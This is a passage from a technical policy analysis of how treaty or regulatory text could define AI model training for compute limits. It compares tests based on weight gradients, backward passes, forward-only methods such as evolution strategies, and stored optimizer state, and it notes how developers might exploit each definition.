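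Training a transcoder changes weights, so the weight-change rule also covers it. Replacing the gradient test with a narrower one would therefore help with attribution, but it would not exempt all interpretability research.

### Counting only weight gradients

A narrower definition would count only computing gradients with respect to a model's weights as training. It would correctly exclude attribution patching, feature visualization, robustness testing and image guidance. But it would also exclude soft prompts, and it would still cover influence functions.

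A test based on whether weight gradients are computed would also count some research as training by accident. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) describes how attribution patching can use values from an ordinary backward pass in PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks. PyTorch normally computes the weight gradients in that pass too, unless the researcher switches this off. Two researchers could therefore run the same study and get the same results, but only the one who left the setting on would count as having trained a model.

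A rule based on weight gradients would be fairly easy to evade. By the time a chip has computed the input gradients, it has had both x and g for every layer, and multiplying them gives the weight gradient. A developer could save these values and multiply them elsewhere, though this would mean storing or moving a great deal of data. The rule would also have to count all of a run's arithmetic if any of it computed weight gradients. If a developer freezes a model's weights and trains added weights amounting to 1% of the original number, the gradients for the added weights take only about 0.5% of the arithmetic. Counting only that part would record a run of 10²⁴ FLOP as about 5 × 10²¹.

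This wording differs from the weight-change rule, but it is worse because it covers research that leaves the model unchanged and misses some work that makes a model more useful.

### Counting only gradients that someone applies

A second wording would require that someone use the gradients to change the weights. This would exclude influence functions, and it would not cover a researcher who merely forgot a setting. But it is the weight-change rule with an added condition, that the change must come from a gradient, which only makes the rule narrower. The definition used by Scher and colleagues already covers everything this wording would, as well as training with no backward pass.

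The wording also leaves unclear where training happens if one data centre computes gradients and sends them to another, which applies them. The first would do almost all the arithmetic without changing a weight. For a model with 70 billion weights, each full gradient in 16-bit numbers would be 140 gigabytes, which is a lot to send after every step but not impossible between large facilities. A treaty should treat the two sites as parts of one run. The MIRI draft can do this because it defines a training run as a whole computational process. The EU's narrower notion of training compute would also count the work at the first site.

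### Exempting safety research

A third option keeps the broad gradient test but exempts safety research. If the exemption covers only studies that leave weights unchanged, the result is close to the weight-change rule, which doesn't cover those studies either. The difference is that image guidance and other commercial uses of gradients would still count as training. If the exemption also covers studies that train something, such as a transcoder or a model that produces fewer made-up facts, the test depends on the purpose of the work, and someone has to decide what counts as safety research.

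The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very difficult to separate safety research from capabilities research, because companies know much more about their own work and most research will probably mix the two. Inspectors also can't identify safety research by the computers it runs on. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", which the company moves between research, model development and customers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares rules for slowing AI development and lists what a regulator would need to observe under each. Under a complete pause, the regulator only needs to check that no compute trains or improves models. If safety research continues during the pause, the regulator must also check that the compute set aside for safety is used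 for that purpose.

Even honest safety research can help a developer build a stronger model. Influence functions, for example, can help identify which data produced an ability, and this helps developers choose data for the next training run. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that researchers should judge attribution methods by how much they help with pretraining decisions. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces circuits inside a model to the data that formed them, presents its method partly as a basis for precise interventions in training. Neither use requires changing the model's weights during the study.

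A size limit on exempt research would stop a company from exempting a large training run by calling it a safety experiment, but it would do less to limit what people learn from small runs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how much compute past advances in training methods had needed and concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow such advances dramatically. The MIRI draft separately restricts research on training methods, and its technical body can exempt activities such as safety evaluations case by case. The United States and China could each veto an exemption. Case-by-case approval is slower than a general exemption, but a company cannot obtain it merely by relabelling a project.

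The AI Futures Project suggests avoiding the question of purpose by requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on research whose results and, with some exceptions, code they publish. A company that used this share to improve its models would pay the full cost of work that its competitors could also use. The minimum would start at around 5% of compute, low enough to tolerate even if all of it went to capabilities, and could later rise to 25%. In its forecasts, the group assumes that safety research on that scale would still advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on them directly.

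This might work for a national slowdown, where the aim is to remove one company's incentive to cheat. It fits a treaty like MIRI's much less well, because publishing a better training method would give it to every developer, including those in countries that had not signed. The MIRI draft also forbids its parties to publish banned research.

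## Can a model be trained without a backward pass?

A developer can improve a model with forward passes alone, by changing the weights slightly, running the model and favouring the changes that help. These methods are decades old, but most researchers thought them impractical for networks with billions of weights. Since 2023, researchers have used them to adapt language models with up to 66 billion weights, sometimes with results close to those of ordinary training. A legal test based on backward passes would miss all of this work. It would miss far less of the pretraining that developers do, because building a good language model from scratch with forward passes alone still costs far too much.

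### Estimating the gradient from two losses

One of the oldest methods is simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), from 1992. The developer picks a random direction z, which is a list with one random number for each weight. The software runs the model twice, with the weights shifted slightly along z and then slightly the opposite way, and compares the two losses:

ĝ = [L(w + εz) − L(w − εz)] / 2ε × z

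Here w is the list of weights, L is the loss and ε is a small number. The fraction is the slope of the loss along z. Multiplying it by z gives ĝ, an estimate of the whole gradient, which the optimizer uses in place of the real one.

The two-weight model has a gradient of (−48, −16). If z is (1, 1) and ε is 0.01, raising both weights by 0.01 gives a loss of 15.365 and lowering both gives 16.645, so the slope along z is −1.28 / 0.02 = −64 and the estimate is (−64, −64). A step with a learning rate of 0.01 cuts the loss from 16 to about 3.8. If z is (1, −1) instead, the slope is −32 and the estimate is (−32, 32). This moves the second weight the wrong way, but the loss still falls, to about 8.6. One step with the exact gradient reduces the loss further than either estimate, to 0.42.

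Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, applied SPSA to large language models in a method called MeZO. The software regenerates z from a stored random seed when needed, so training takes no more memory than inference. They fine-tuned a model with 13 billion weights on 11 language tasks, using 1,000 examples for each. On seven tasks, MeZO or one of its variants came within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning or beat it. It was well behind on some others. For example, on a test of whether one statement follows from another, it scored 69.6%, while ordinary fine-tuning scored 83.9%. For models with 30 and 66 billion weights, they compared MeZO only with the unmodified model and with putting examples in the prompt, and it beat both on most tasks.

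MeZO worked only when the researchers phrased each task as a prompt, which makes the task resemble the text prediction used in pretraining. This was an early sign that the method depends heavily on what the model has already learned.

### Averaging many random changes

The average of the two estimates above, (−64, −64) and (−32, 32), is (−48, −16), which is exactly the gradient. With billions of weights an average over a few directions is much less accurate, but evolution strategies rely on the same idea. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, make k copies of a model in each round and add different random noise, zᵢ, to the weights of each. Every copy attempts the same problems and gets a reward. The software converts the rewards to scores, Sᵢ, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, and then updates the original weights:

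w ← w + α × (1/k) × Σ Sᵢzᵢ

where α is the learning rate. Copies that did better than average pull the weights towards their own noise, and the others push the weights away. The method needs only a score for each attempt, so it can take the place of reinforcement learning.

Running thousands of different copies of a model is slow, because chips work fastest when many inputs share the same weights. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem with EGGROLL, a method they describe in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*. For a layer whose weights form an m × n matrix, they build the noise from two thin matrices, as E = ABᵀ/√r, where A is m × r and B is n × r. When r is 1, the noise for a 4,096 × 4,096 layer takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. The chip can multiply all the inputs by the shared weights in one large operation, then add a quickly computed correction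 for each copy. EGGROLL ran at up to 91% of the speed of ordinary inference. The simpler noise reduces accuracy only slightly, and Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that it adds only 0.098% to the sampling variance in a layer of width 4,096.

### Exact slopes without a backward pass

Forward-mode differentiation finds the slope along z exactly, in one forward pass. Alongside each value, the software calculates how fast that value changes as the weights move along z. In the two-weight model with z = (1, 1), h is 2 and changes at a rate of 2. The output is 6 and changes at a rate of 1 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 8. The slope of the loss with respect to the output was −8, so the loss changes at a rate of −8 × 8 = −64, the same as with SPSA. The developer still has to multiply this slope by a random direction, so the estimate of the gradient is no better than SPSA's. Malladi and colleagues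 note that earlier attempts to train networks this way had limited success.

Local methods give each layer its own objective, so no error signal has to travel back through the network. The best known is the forward-forward algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in November 2022 (Gandhi, Gala and colleagues, *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm*, 2023). It replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass (*The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, 2025). One pass uses real data, and the other uses "negative" data, such as a picture with the wrong label. Each layer calculates a "goodness", usually the sum of the squares of its activations, G = Σ hⱼ². The algorithm adjusts the layer's weights to raise G on real data and lower it on negative data. Each layer's objective depends only on its own input and output, so the software can calculate the slopes for its weights directly. *Energy-Efficient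 Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes this as fitting a sequence of networks with one hidden layer each, rather than one deep network.

*NoProp* (2025) also removes the need for a full forward pass during training. Each layer learns separately to recover the correct label from a noisy version of it. The paper reports better results than earlier methods without backpropagation, but its benchmarks were handwritten digits and small photographs. Gandhi and colleagues extended forward-forward from digits to film reviews and believed this was its first use outside computer vision. Neither result provides much evidence about training a large language model.

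Local methods such as forward-forward matter for legal wording because they compute exact gradients for each layer's weights without a backward pass through the network. A rule about weight gradients would cover forward-forward, but a rule about backward passes might not. MeZO is harder to classify because it estimates the gradient, and lawyers could argue about whether that counts as computing one. *GRZO* (2026), which proposes a more efficient version of MeZO, describes such optimizers as still performing gradient descent, but with an approximate gradient.

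### Why the number of weights matters

In a large model, one random direction reveals very little about the gradient. Let d be the number of weights and k the number of random directions the developer averages at each step. The squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is a measure of accuracy: 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. For directions made of random +1s and −1s, Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding*, prove that the average squared error of the estimate is (d − 1)/k times the squared length of the gradient. The squared cosine is therefore about

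1 / (1 + (d − 1)/k) = k / (k + d − 1)

which is close to k/d when k is much smaller than d. For the two-weight model with one direction, the formula gives 1/2. The actual values for the two directions above are 0.8 and 0.2, which average 1/2.

For a model with 7 billion weights and 30 directions, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients is about 4 × 10⁻⁹. The two are within 0.004 degrees of perpendicular, so almost all of each step is wasted. If the loss curved equally in every direction, progress per step would be proportional to the squared cosine, and training would take about 230 million times as many steps as with exact gradients.

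The number of directions that must be averaged for a given accuracy grows with the number of weights. The compute needed to test each direction does too, so the total compute grows with the square of the model's size. The earlier example run, with 10 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens, took 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. With 10 billion directions per step and two forward passes for each, it would take about 8 × 10³² FLOP, and the noise in each estimate would still be as large as the signal.

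### Why fine-tuning does much better than this

MeZO ran for 20,000 steps on the 13-billion-weight model, only 32 times the 625 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, though on that calculation it should have failed completely. Malladi and colleagues' explanation is that noise in a step does harm only where the loss curves, and that after pretraining the loss seems nearly flat in most directions.

The argument uses the Hessian, H, a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss. Its trace, Tr(H), is the sum of the curvatures over all independent directions, and ‖H‖ is the largest of them. For a step with learning rate η along one random direction, the expected change in the loss is roughly

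−η|g|² + ½η²|g|² Tr(H)

where |g| is the length of the gradient. The first term is the gain from moving downhill and the second is the loss from overshooting. The best learning rate is 1/Tr(H), which lowers the loss by |g|²/2Tr(H). With the exact gradient, ‖H‖ replaces Tr(H) in the worst case, and the loss falls by |g|²/2‖H‖. The random method is therefore slower by a factor of

r = Tr(H) / ‖H‖

which is called the effective rank. If the loss curves equally in every direction, r equals the number of weights, and the pessimistic calculation is right. If it curves equally in 200 directions and is flat in all the others, r is 200, however large the model is. Averaging 30 directions would then reduce the slowdown to about 7. The figure of 200 is plausible: *On the Convergence of Zeroth-Order Federated Tuning for Large Language Models* (2024) cites evidence that fine-tuning can take place in a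 subspace of 200 dimensions or fewer.

Later experiments fit this explanation. If most directions are flat, random methods should move the weights a long way without much effect. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that evolution strategies moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as reinforcement learning did, but resetting most of the smaller changes to zero barely affected performance on the task. Larger models also needed fewer copies. Cutting the number from 64 to 16 lowered the reward by 0.035 for a model with half a billion weights, but by only 0.003 for one with 3 billion.

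These results are not backed by a direct measurement of effective rank. *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) notes that measuring it takes a lot of computation, and the measurement in *Lean Clients, Full Accuracy* (2026) comes from a small image classifier. That paper also cites work suggesting that fine-tuning changes the weights in relatively few independent directions, while pretraining may need many more. If so, the low effective rank is partly a product of pretraining, and a developer starting from random weights could not rely on it.

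### Results in post-training

Qiu and colleagues reported that evolution strategies beat reinforcement learning. Their main test was Countdown, in which a model has to combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. With 30 copies of the model per round, their evolution strategy raised a 7-billion-weight model's accuracy from 31.2% to 66.8%, while their best reinforcement learning run reached 55.1%. The evolution strategy also did better on the six other models they tried.

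Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, could not reproduce that advantage. They used Qiu and colleagues' code for the evolution strategy but a different implementation of GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to each question. GRPO scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by three or four points. On Countdown, a Llama model with a billion weights got similar scores with evolution strategies in the two studies, 16.8% and 15.2%, but its GRPO score was 14.5% in the first study and 37.6% in the second. Weak reinforcement learning baselines may therefore explain much of the original result, although the groups' settings and evaluations may also have differed.

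Ba and colleagues gave both methods the same number of FLOP by using 32 random directions for the evolution strategy and 8 answers per question for GRPO. GRPO uses 8N FLOP per token because it both generates each answer and trains on it, while the evolution strategy only generates it, which takes 2N. For a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model, average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 47.7% to 52.9% with GRPO and to 49.9% with the evolution strategy. When the model had 32 attempts at each problem and needed only one to be right, the evolution strategy scored slightly higher, at 78.9% against 78.0%. For a 7-billion-weight model trained on easier problems, single-attempt accuracy across six tests rose from 60.1% to 61.0% with GRPO and fell to 59.6% with the evolution strategy.

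The largest of these post-training experiments used models with 14 billion weights. Sarkar and colleagues trained one for 12 hours on 32 GPUs, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 13% to 30%. They could not run GRPO for comparison because it needed too much memory. On a 1.5-billion-weight model, given the same time on one GPU, EGGROLL reached 35% on Countdown and GRPO reached 23%. But the model favoured EGGROLL because it was a recurrent network, which leaves more memory free for testing copies, so EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once and GRPO only 64.

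Forgetting may be a drawback. Abdi and colleagues found that as training on Countdown continued, their model got worse on an unrelated test of common sense, while the version trained with GRPO stayed stable. A change to the weights that has little effect on one task can still affect another. Ba and colleagues saw no general decline on tasks outside the training data and attributed Abdi and colleagues' result to overfitting on a small training set of 200 examples.

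Compute also remains a problem. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) observes that standard evolution strategies often take substantial GPU-hours. But the methods are still improving. Kaya and Hashemi halved the number of model runs per direction, and their version did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 post-training tests and significantly worse in none.

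### Pretraining from scratch

The results for pretraining are much weaker. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model with six layers and 256 values per token, starting from random weights. They tested up to 1,048,576 random variations at each step. The final loss was 3.40 bits per byte of text, slightly lower than the 3.58 of a similarly sized model they trained with backpropagation, but reaching it took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The backpropagation baseline also used a basic optimizer and a different type of network, so a better-tuned baseline might well have reached a lower loss. With only two variations per step, which is comparable to MeZO, the loss was far higher.

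Chaubard and colleagues provide a more useful comparison, from September 2026. They trained models with about 8.4 million weights, roughly a thousandth of the size of a small modern chatbot, on a large collection of web text. After 50 GPU-hours, backpropagation had reached a loss of 1.02 nats per byte, while SPSA on a single network had reached 2.12. The first model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely bytes each time, and the second as if it were choosing among 8.4. (The hardware and training settings differed somewhat between the two.)

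Chaubard and colleagues proposed splitting the model into independent experts, each with its own data and loss, so that the estimation error depends on the size of one expert rather than the whole model. Two experts worked better than one. With 256 experts the estimates were far more accurate, but each expert was tiny and could not learn from the others' data. That version reached a loss of 1.71 after about 42,000 GPU-hours, more than 800 times what backpropagation had used to reach 1.02. The researchers say their methods show no training advantage over backpropagation on this task. Their method also still uses exact gradients, calculated locally by the software, to train the output layer.

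Other attempts include one, cited by Chaubard and colleagues, that used structured random perturbations to pretrain GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. None of these attempts comes close to a frontier model, and the theory gives a reason to expect the gap to widen with size. A developer could not pretrain a frontier model this way today just by buying more chips, though a new method could change that, perhaps by dividing a large model into parts more effectively.

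### What a backward-pass test would miss

For now, a test based on backward passes would work reasonably well for pretraining. A company that tried to evade it by pretraining with only forward passes would gain little, because it would spend a lot of money and get a poor model.

A test based on backward passes fails for post-training. Evolution strategies already do much of what reinforcement learning does for models with up to 14 billion weights, with comparable computation in some experiments. These studies did not test them on frontier models, whose training involves longer tasks and many more of them. But the finding that larger models need fewer copies suggests that size alone need not be an obstacle. A company facing a ban on backward passes would also accept some inefficiency. An evolution strategy that took ten times as much computation as GRPO would still be worth using if the law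 limited GRPO but not the alternative.

If the MIRI draft's limit on post-training counted only runs with a backward pass, a company could train a public model with 70 billion weights using an evolution strategy and 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the limit. That is enough compute for about 7 trillion tokens of scored attempts. All of it would count as inference, even if an inspector noticed something unusual.

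Small adaptations matter less. MeZO can tune a model to classify film reviews or answer questions about a passage, but most treaties would not need to prohibit this. An existing threshold such as the draft's 10²² FLOP would exempt nearly all such work, regardless of the training method.

### Does adding "other search methods" repair the definition?

A drafter could extend the test to cover "backward passes or other search methods". This would include evolution strategies, but without a reference to weights it would also include much ordinary inference. A reasoning model that writes 100 solutions and returns the best one is searching, and so is a chess program or a company that tries 50 versions of a prompt. The MIRI draft avoids most of this problem because its definition covers a search only if it optimizes an AI's parameters, which makes the definition a form of the weight-change rule.

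What counts as training is still somewhat vague. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) tested a method that barely resembles it. They created up to 5,000 versions of a model by adding random noise to its weights, tested each version on a small set of problems, kept the best 50 and combined their answers by voting. The method made no successive updates. For models with up to 8 billion weights, it mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies at equal training compute, although part of the gain came from better formatting of answers, and voting required 50 times as much compute per answer. They found that helpful random changes are more common in larger pretrained models and extremely rare in untrained ones.

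This method selects weights without adjusting them step by step. It is clearly a search, and the chosen weights perform better than the originals, so the MIRI wording probably covers it. But *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) reports similar gains with every weight frozen. The software adds a fixed set of random numbers to the model's scores for the possible next tokens, then selects and votes as before. Whether this counts as training depends on whether those numbers are parameters. Many networks have a list of such numbers, called an output bias, which developers train with the rest of the network. The draft's broad explanation of parameters would arguably include the added numbers, but a company could reasonably say it had only changed a setting on the output.

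| Method | Backward pass through the network? | Exact slopes? | Adjusts or selects weights by performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPSA and MeZO | No | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | No | No | Yes |
| Forward-mode gradients | No | Yes, along one direction at a time | Yes |
| Forward-forward | No | Yes, within each layer | Yes |
| Random changes to weights, with selection | No | No | Yes |
| Random changes to output scores, with selection | No | No | Only if the added numbers count as weights |

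The wording of the last column would make a clearer rule than "search": training is any process that adjusts or selects a model's weights according to measured performance. It would also settle whether weight averaging counts as training, which the MIRI draft leaves uncertain. Averaging two models once would not count, but trying 1,000 averages and keeping the best would. The rule would also cover routine choices, such as comparing two finished versions of a model before releasing one, but a compute threshold would exempt most of these. If a company tested 5,000 variations of a 7-billion-weight model on 200 problems each, with answers of 1,000 tokens, the total would be only 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

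A size threshold doesn't help when the same forward passes both serve customers and train the model. A company could answer each customer with a slightly different random variation of its model and use customers' ratings of the answers as scores in an evolution strategy. EGGROLL was built to run many variations at close to the speed of ordinary inference, so the extra computation could be small. Customer ratings are noisy, and no experiment described here tested this method, but a treaty would have to specify how to count the traffic. Counting it as training could put a popular service over the limit even if its model learned very little, while exempting it would let the company train on it without limit. Counting it is the safer rule, since a company that wants its traffic treated as inference can stop using the ratings to change the weights.

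## Does stored optimizer state show that a model is being trained?

In most large training runs, the optimizer keeps running records of past gradients for every weight. Inference does not use these records, so a drafter might define training as holding them. An inspector could look for them without catching a computation in progress, because they stay in memory or on disk between steps. The main weakness of this test is that optimizers now need less state. The leading open models are trained with about half as much per weight as the older standard, and experimental methods train small language models with almost none.

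### What an optimizer remembers

Each training step uses only a small sample of the data, so its gradient is noisy. Suppose the slope for weight A alternates between 10 and −10, while the slope for weight B is always 1. An optimizer that followed only the latest gradient would move A back and forth and move B only a tenth as far at each step, even though only B's slope has a consistent direction.

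Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, dealt with this by keeping two averages for every weight. On each step, the software takes the weight's new slope, g, and calculates

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − α × m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here m and v are running averages of the gradient and its square. The settings β₁ and β₂ control how slowly old gradients fade, α is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero and stay too close to it at first, so on step t the software uses the corrected values m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ).

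For weight B, m̂ and √v̂ both equal 1, so Adam moves it by the full learning rate at every step. For weight A, the slopes nearly cancel in m while √v̂ is 10, so if β₁ is 0.9, Adam soon moves A back and forth by only about 5% of the learning rate.

These averages mostly reflect recent gradients. *Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings that developers have disclosed for prominent language models, most commonly 0.9 for β₁ and 0.95 for β₂. With those values, gradients more than 100 steps old account for less than 0.01% of m and about 0.6% of v. A long run can have hundreds of thousands of steps, so the state contains very little information about most of the run.

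### Sixteen bytes per weight

Developers usually train in mixed precision, doing most of the arithmetic with short numbers for speed and updating the weights with longer ones for accuracy. The standard count of the memory this takes comes from *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses it.

| Item | Bytes per weight | For 70 billion weights |
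|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Master copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| The two averages, m and v, 32-bit | 8 | 560 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1,120 GB |

The master copy is needed because individual updates are tiny. Adding 0.0001 to a 16-bit number near 1 leaves it unchanged after rounding, so many updates would be lost without a more precise copy.

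Inference needs only the memory in the first row, 140 gigabytes, plus a working cache for the text being processed. A busy service may fill the rest of its chips' memory with that cache, and training needs extra memory for activations. Measuring total memory use is therefore a poor substitute for finding the optimizer state itself.

A legal definition would also have to specify what counts as state. Rajbhandari and colleagues include the master copy, which brings the state to 840 gigabytes. But the master copy is a higher-precision version of the model, and a company could run inference from it. The two averages are better evidence of training because they aren't used to produce outputs.

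### Where developers keep the state

A large model and its optimizer state do not fit on one chip, so developers shard them, or split them across many chips. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculate that a model with a trillion weights needs about 16 terabytes of memory, or 16 gigabytes on each of 1,024 chips. For a 70-billion-weight model on the same number of chips, the optimizer's two averages would take up about 0.55 gigabytes per chip, less than 1% of an 80-gigabyte H100's memory. An inspector who examined a handful of chips would find only fragments of the model and its optimizer state.

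Optimizer state also has no standard layout to look for. Adam treats each weight separately, so the software can split its state across chips at any point. Muon, a newer optimizer, needs whole matrices of weights at once. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes assigning complete matrices to chips, with at most five per chip for the parts of the model that every token uses.

Developers can also offload optimizer state, which means moving it off the AI chips when it isn't in use. *Motif 3* (2026) describes software that does this for a model with 314 billion weights. The software moves the state to the host computer's ordinary memory after every step and brings most of it back layer by layer during the next backward pass. *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) mentions a system that can also use solid-state drives. A rule about state would therefore have to cover the whole facility, not just its AI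 chips.

Optimizer state is easiest to find in a checkpoint. Long runs often crash, so developers regularly save everything they need to resume. For a run with Adam, they save the master copy of the weights, Adam's two running averages, the step number, the position in the data, and the random seeds. They can leave out the gradients, because the next step computes new ones, and the 16-bit weights, because the software can recreate them by rounding the master copy. A checkpoint therefore takes about 12 bytes per weight, or 840 gigabytes for 70 billion weights, which is six times the size of the file needed to serve the model.

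### The case for the test

Gradients exist only briefly, and a weight file looks the same whether its owner is training the model or serving it. A checkpoint lasts, so a developer can declare it, along with its size and a cryptographic fingerprint, and an inspector can later ask to see it. A company would also have trouble explaining why a data centre it had declared inference-only held 560 gigabytes of averaged gradients.

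The test handles interpretability better than the gradient test does. Attribution patching and influence functions need no optimizer state. Feature visualization often needs some, but only about 6 megabytes for a 512-by-512-pixel image, and a rule that counts only optimizer state for a model's weights would ignore it.

### Training with less state

The test works less well because not every serious training run needs two averages per weight. Memory on AI chips is expensive, so researchers have spent years trying to train models without storing these averages.

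One approach is to store the averages less precisely, for example as 8-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes per weight instead of 8. But v changes slowly. If β₂ is 0.999, a typical step changes v by around 0.1%, which can be too small for a low-precision number to record, so v stops responding to new gradients. *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training* (2026) found that periodically resetting the state helps. In models with a billion weights, resets combined with randomised rounding lowered the final loss with both 16-bit and 8-bit state. With one form of 4-bit state, a small model failed to converge without resets.

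Optimizers can also share values between weights. *AdamPM* (2026) keeps one value of v for every 8 or 16 weights and reports results comparable to Adam's. Adafactor, an older method, keeps an average for each row and column of a weight matrix and estimates v from those averages. For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, it stores 16,384 numbers instead of 67 million. Google used Adafactor to train T5, a language model with up to 11 billion weights.

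GaLore and APOLLO use low-rank compression. Both project the gradient matrix onto a much narrower one and keep Adam's averages only for the narrower matrix. GaLore then expands the resulting update to full size, while APOLLO uses the narrower matrix to calculate how much to scale the full gradient.

Lion and Muon drop v. Lion keeps one average per weight and uses only the sign of the update it computes, so every weight moves by the same amount. *SAGE* (2026) credits Lion with showing that developers can halve the state without slowing training. Muon also halves the state by keeping one average per weight, but it updates each matrix as a whole. The matrix of averages, M, can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ lists how strongly M acts in each direction. Muon sets all of those strengths to 1 and applies UVᵀ, so that a few dominant directions don't take up most of the update. *Spectral Scaling Laws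 of Muon* (2026) cites a finding that Muon needs half as much compute as AdamW, a common variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. *DMuon* (2026) reports that Muon's average step time can be within 2% of AdamW's.

### Training with no state

Plain gradient descent stores no optimizer state, but it works badly for language models. *Memory-Efficient LLM Pretraining via Minimalist Optimizer Design* (Glentis, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method did not reach a reasonable result on a model with 130 million weights at any learning rate tested.

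They then asked how little they had to add. Part of Adam's benefit comes from dividing by √v̂, which evens out the size of the updates. An optimizer can do something similar without any stored state, such as by rescaling each column of the current gradient matrix to the same length, or by applying Muon's operation to the current gradient instead of to an average. The researchers measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

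| Optimizer | State? | 60 million weights | 130 million | 350 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Yes | 30.05 | 23.13 | 18.77 |
| Adam, stabilised version | Yes | 28.77 | 22.20 | 16.80 |
| Muon's operation on the current gradient | No | 34.15 | 25.25 | 18.73 |
| Column rescaling | No | 39.89 | 28.85 | 20.38 |

At 350 million weights, one stateless method matched ordinary Adam but was still clearly behind the stabilised version. The gap between the stateless methods and both versions of Adam narrowed as the models grew.

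The final design, called SCALE, combines column rescaling with a running average for the output layer only, because the gradients there are the noisiest. It matched or beat Adam on models with up to a billion weights while using 35% to 45% as much total memory. For a model with 7 billion weights, it needed 2% more memory than plain gradient descent and reached a lower perplexity than Muon and APOLLO.

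The table below estimates the state each method would need for a model with 70 billion weights. The figures exclude the master copy and assume 32-bit numbers, except where stated, and a model made mostly of square matrices 8,192 weights wide.

| Method | State | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 560 GB | The usual baseline |
| AdamPM, groups of 16 | 298 GB | Comparable to tuned Adam |
| Lion | 280 GB | Training no slower than with Adam |
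| Muon | About 280 GB | About twice AdamW's compute efficiency |
| GaLore, compressed to a quarter of the width | 210 GB | Worse than SCALE |
| APOLLO, compressed to a quarter of the width | 140 GB | Worse than SCALE |
| Adam, 8-bit averages | 140 GB | Works at a billion weights, better with resets |
| SCALE, with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens | 4 GB | Matched or beat Adam up to a billion weights |
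| Adafactor, keeping only row and column averages | Under 1 GB | Good enough for T5 |
| Column rescaling | None | Perplexity 9% above Adam's at 350 million weights |
| Plain gradient descent | None | Failed at 130 million weights |

These results come from separate experiments, and some may overstate the new methods' advantage. *AdamPM* reports that a carefully tuned Adam did much better than the Adam baselines in several earlier papers on saving memory. The models are also small, and no result here shows that a stateless optimizer could train a model with hundreds of billions of weights. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, lists the amount of state that training needs as an open question.

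Still, a company facing a ban on stored optimizer state could train without it and accept a somewhat worse model or a longer run. This makes the state test easier to evade in pretraining than the backward-pass test. In post-training, a company could evade both tests by using evolution strategies, which can work without stored averages.

### What frontier developers use

Dereich and colleagues examined the 28 highest-scoring language models on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Every optimizer they could identify was a version of Adam or Muon. *On MUON optimization* (2026) adds that Muon is now much more common than AdamW among the top models with a disclosed optimizer. Several developers don't disclose their optimizer, so an inspector could not assume that they also use a version of Adam or Muon.

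Developers of open models have moved quickly from AdamW to Muon. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) reviews the published training methods of GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which have between 355 billion and 1.6 trillion weights. All three developers used Muon for most of the weights and kept AdamW for a few parts, such as the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back.

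DeepSeek's next model has an extra 196 billion weights in large lookup tables. Adam's two averages for these weights would take about 1.6 terabytes at 32 bits. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes replacing Adam there, and in the token layers, with a method that needs only one average. DeepSeek did this to save memory, but found that the new method also trained the model better. DeepSeek now uses AdamW only for small items such as biases and scaling factors.

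If a drafter had defined optimizer state a few years ago as two running averages per weight, the definition would already miss most of the weights in these models. Looser wording, such as "any record of past gradients", would cover Muon and SCALE but not a method that uses only the current gradient.

### State without training

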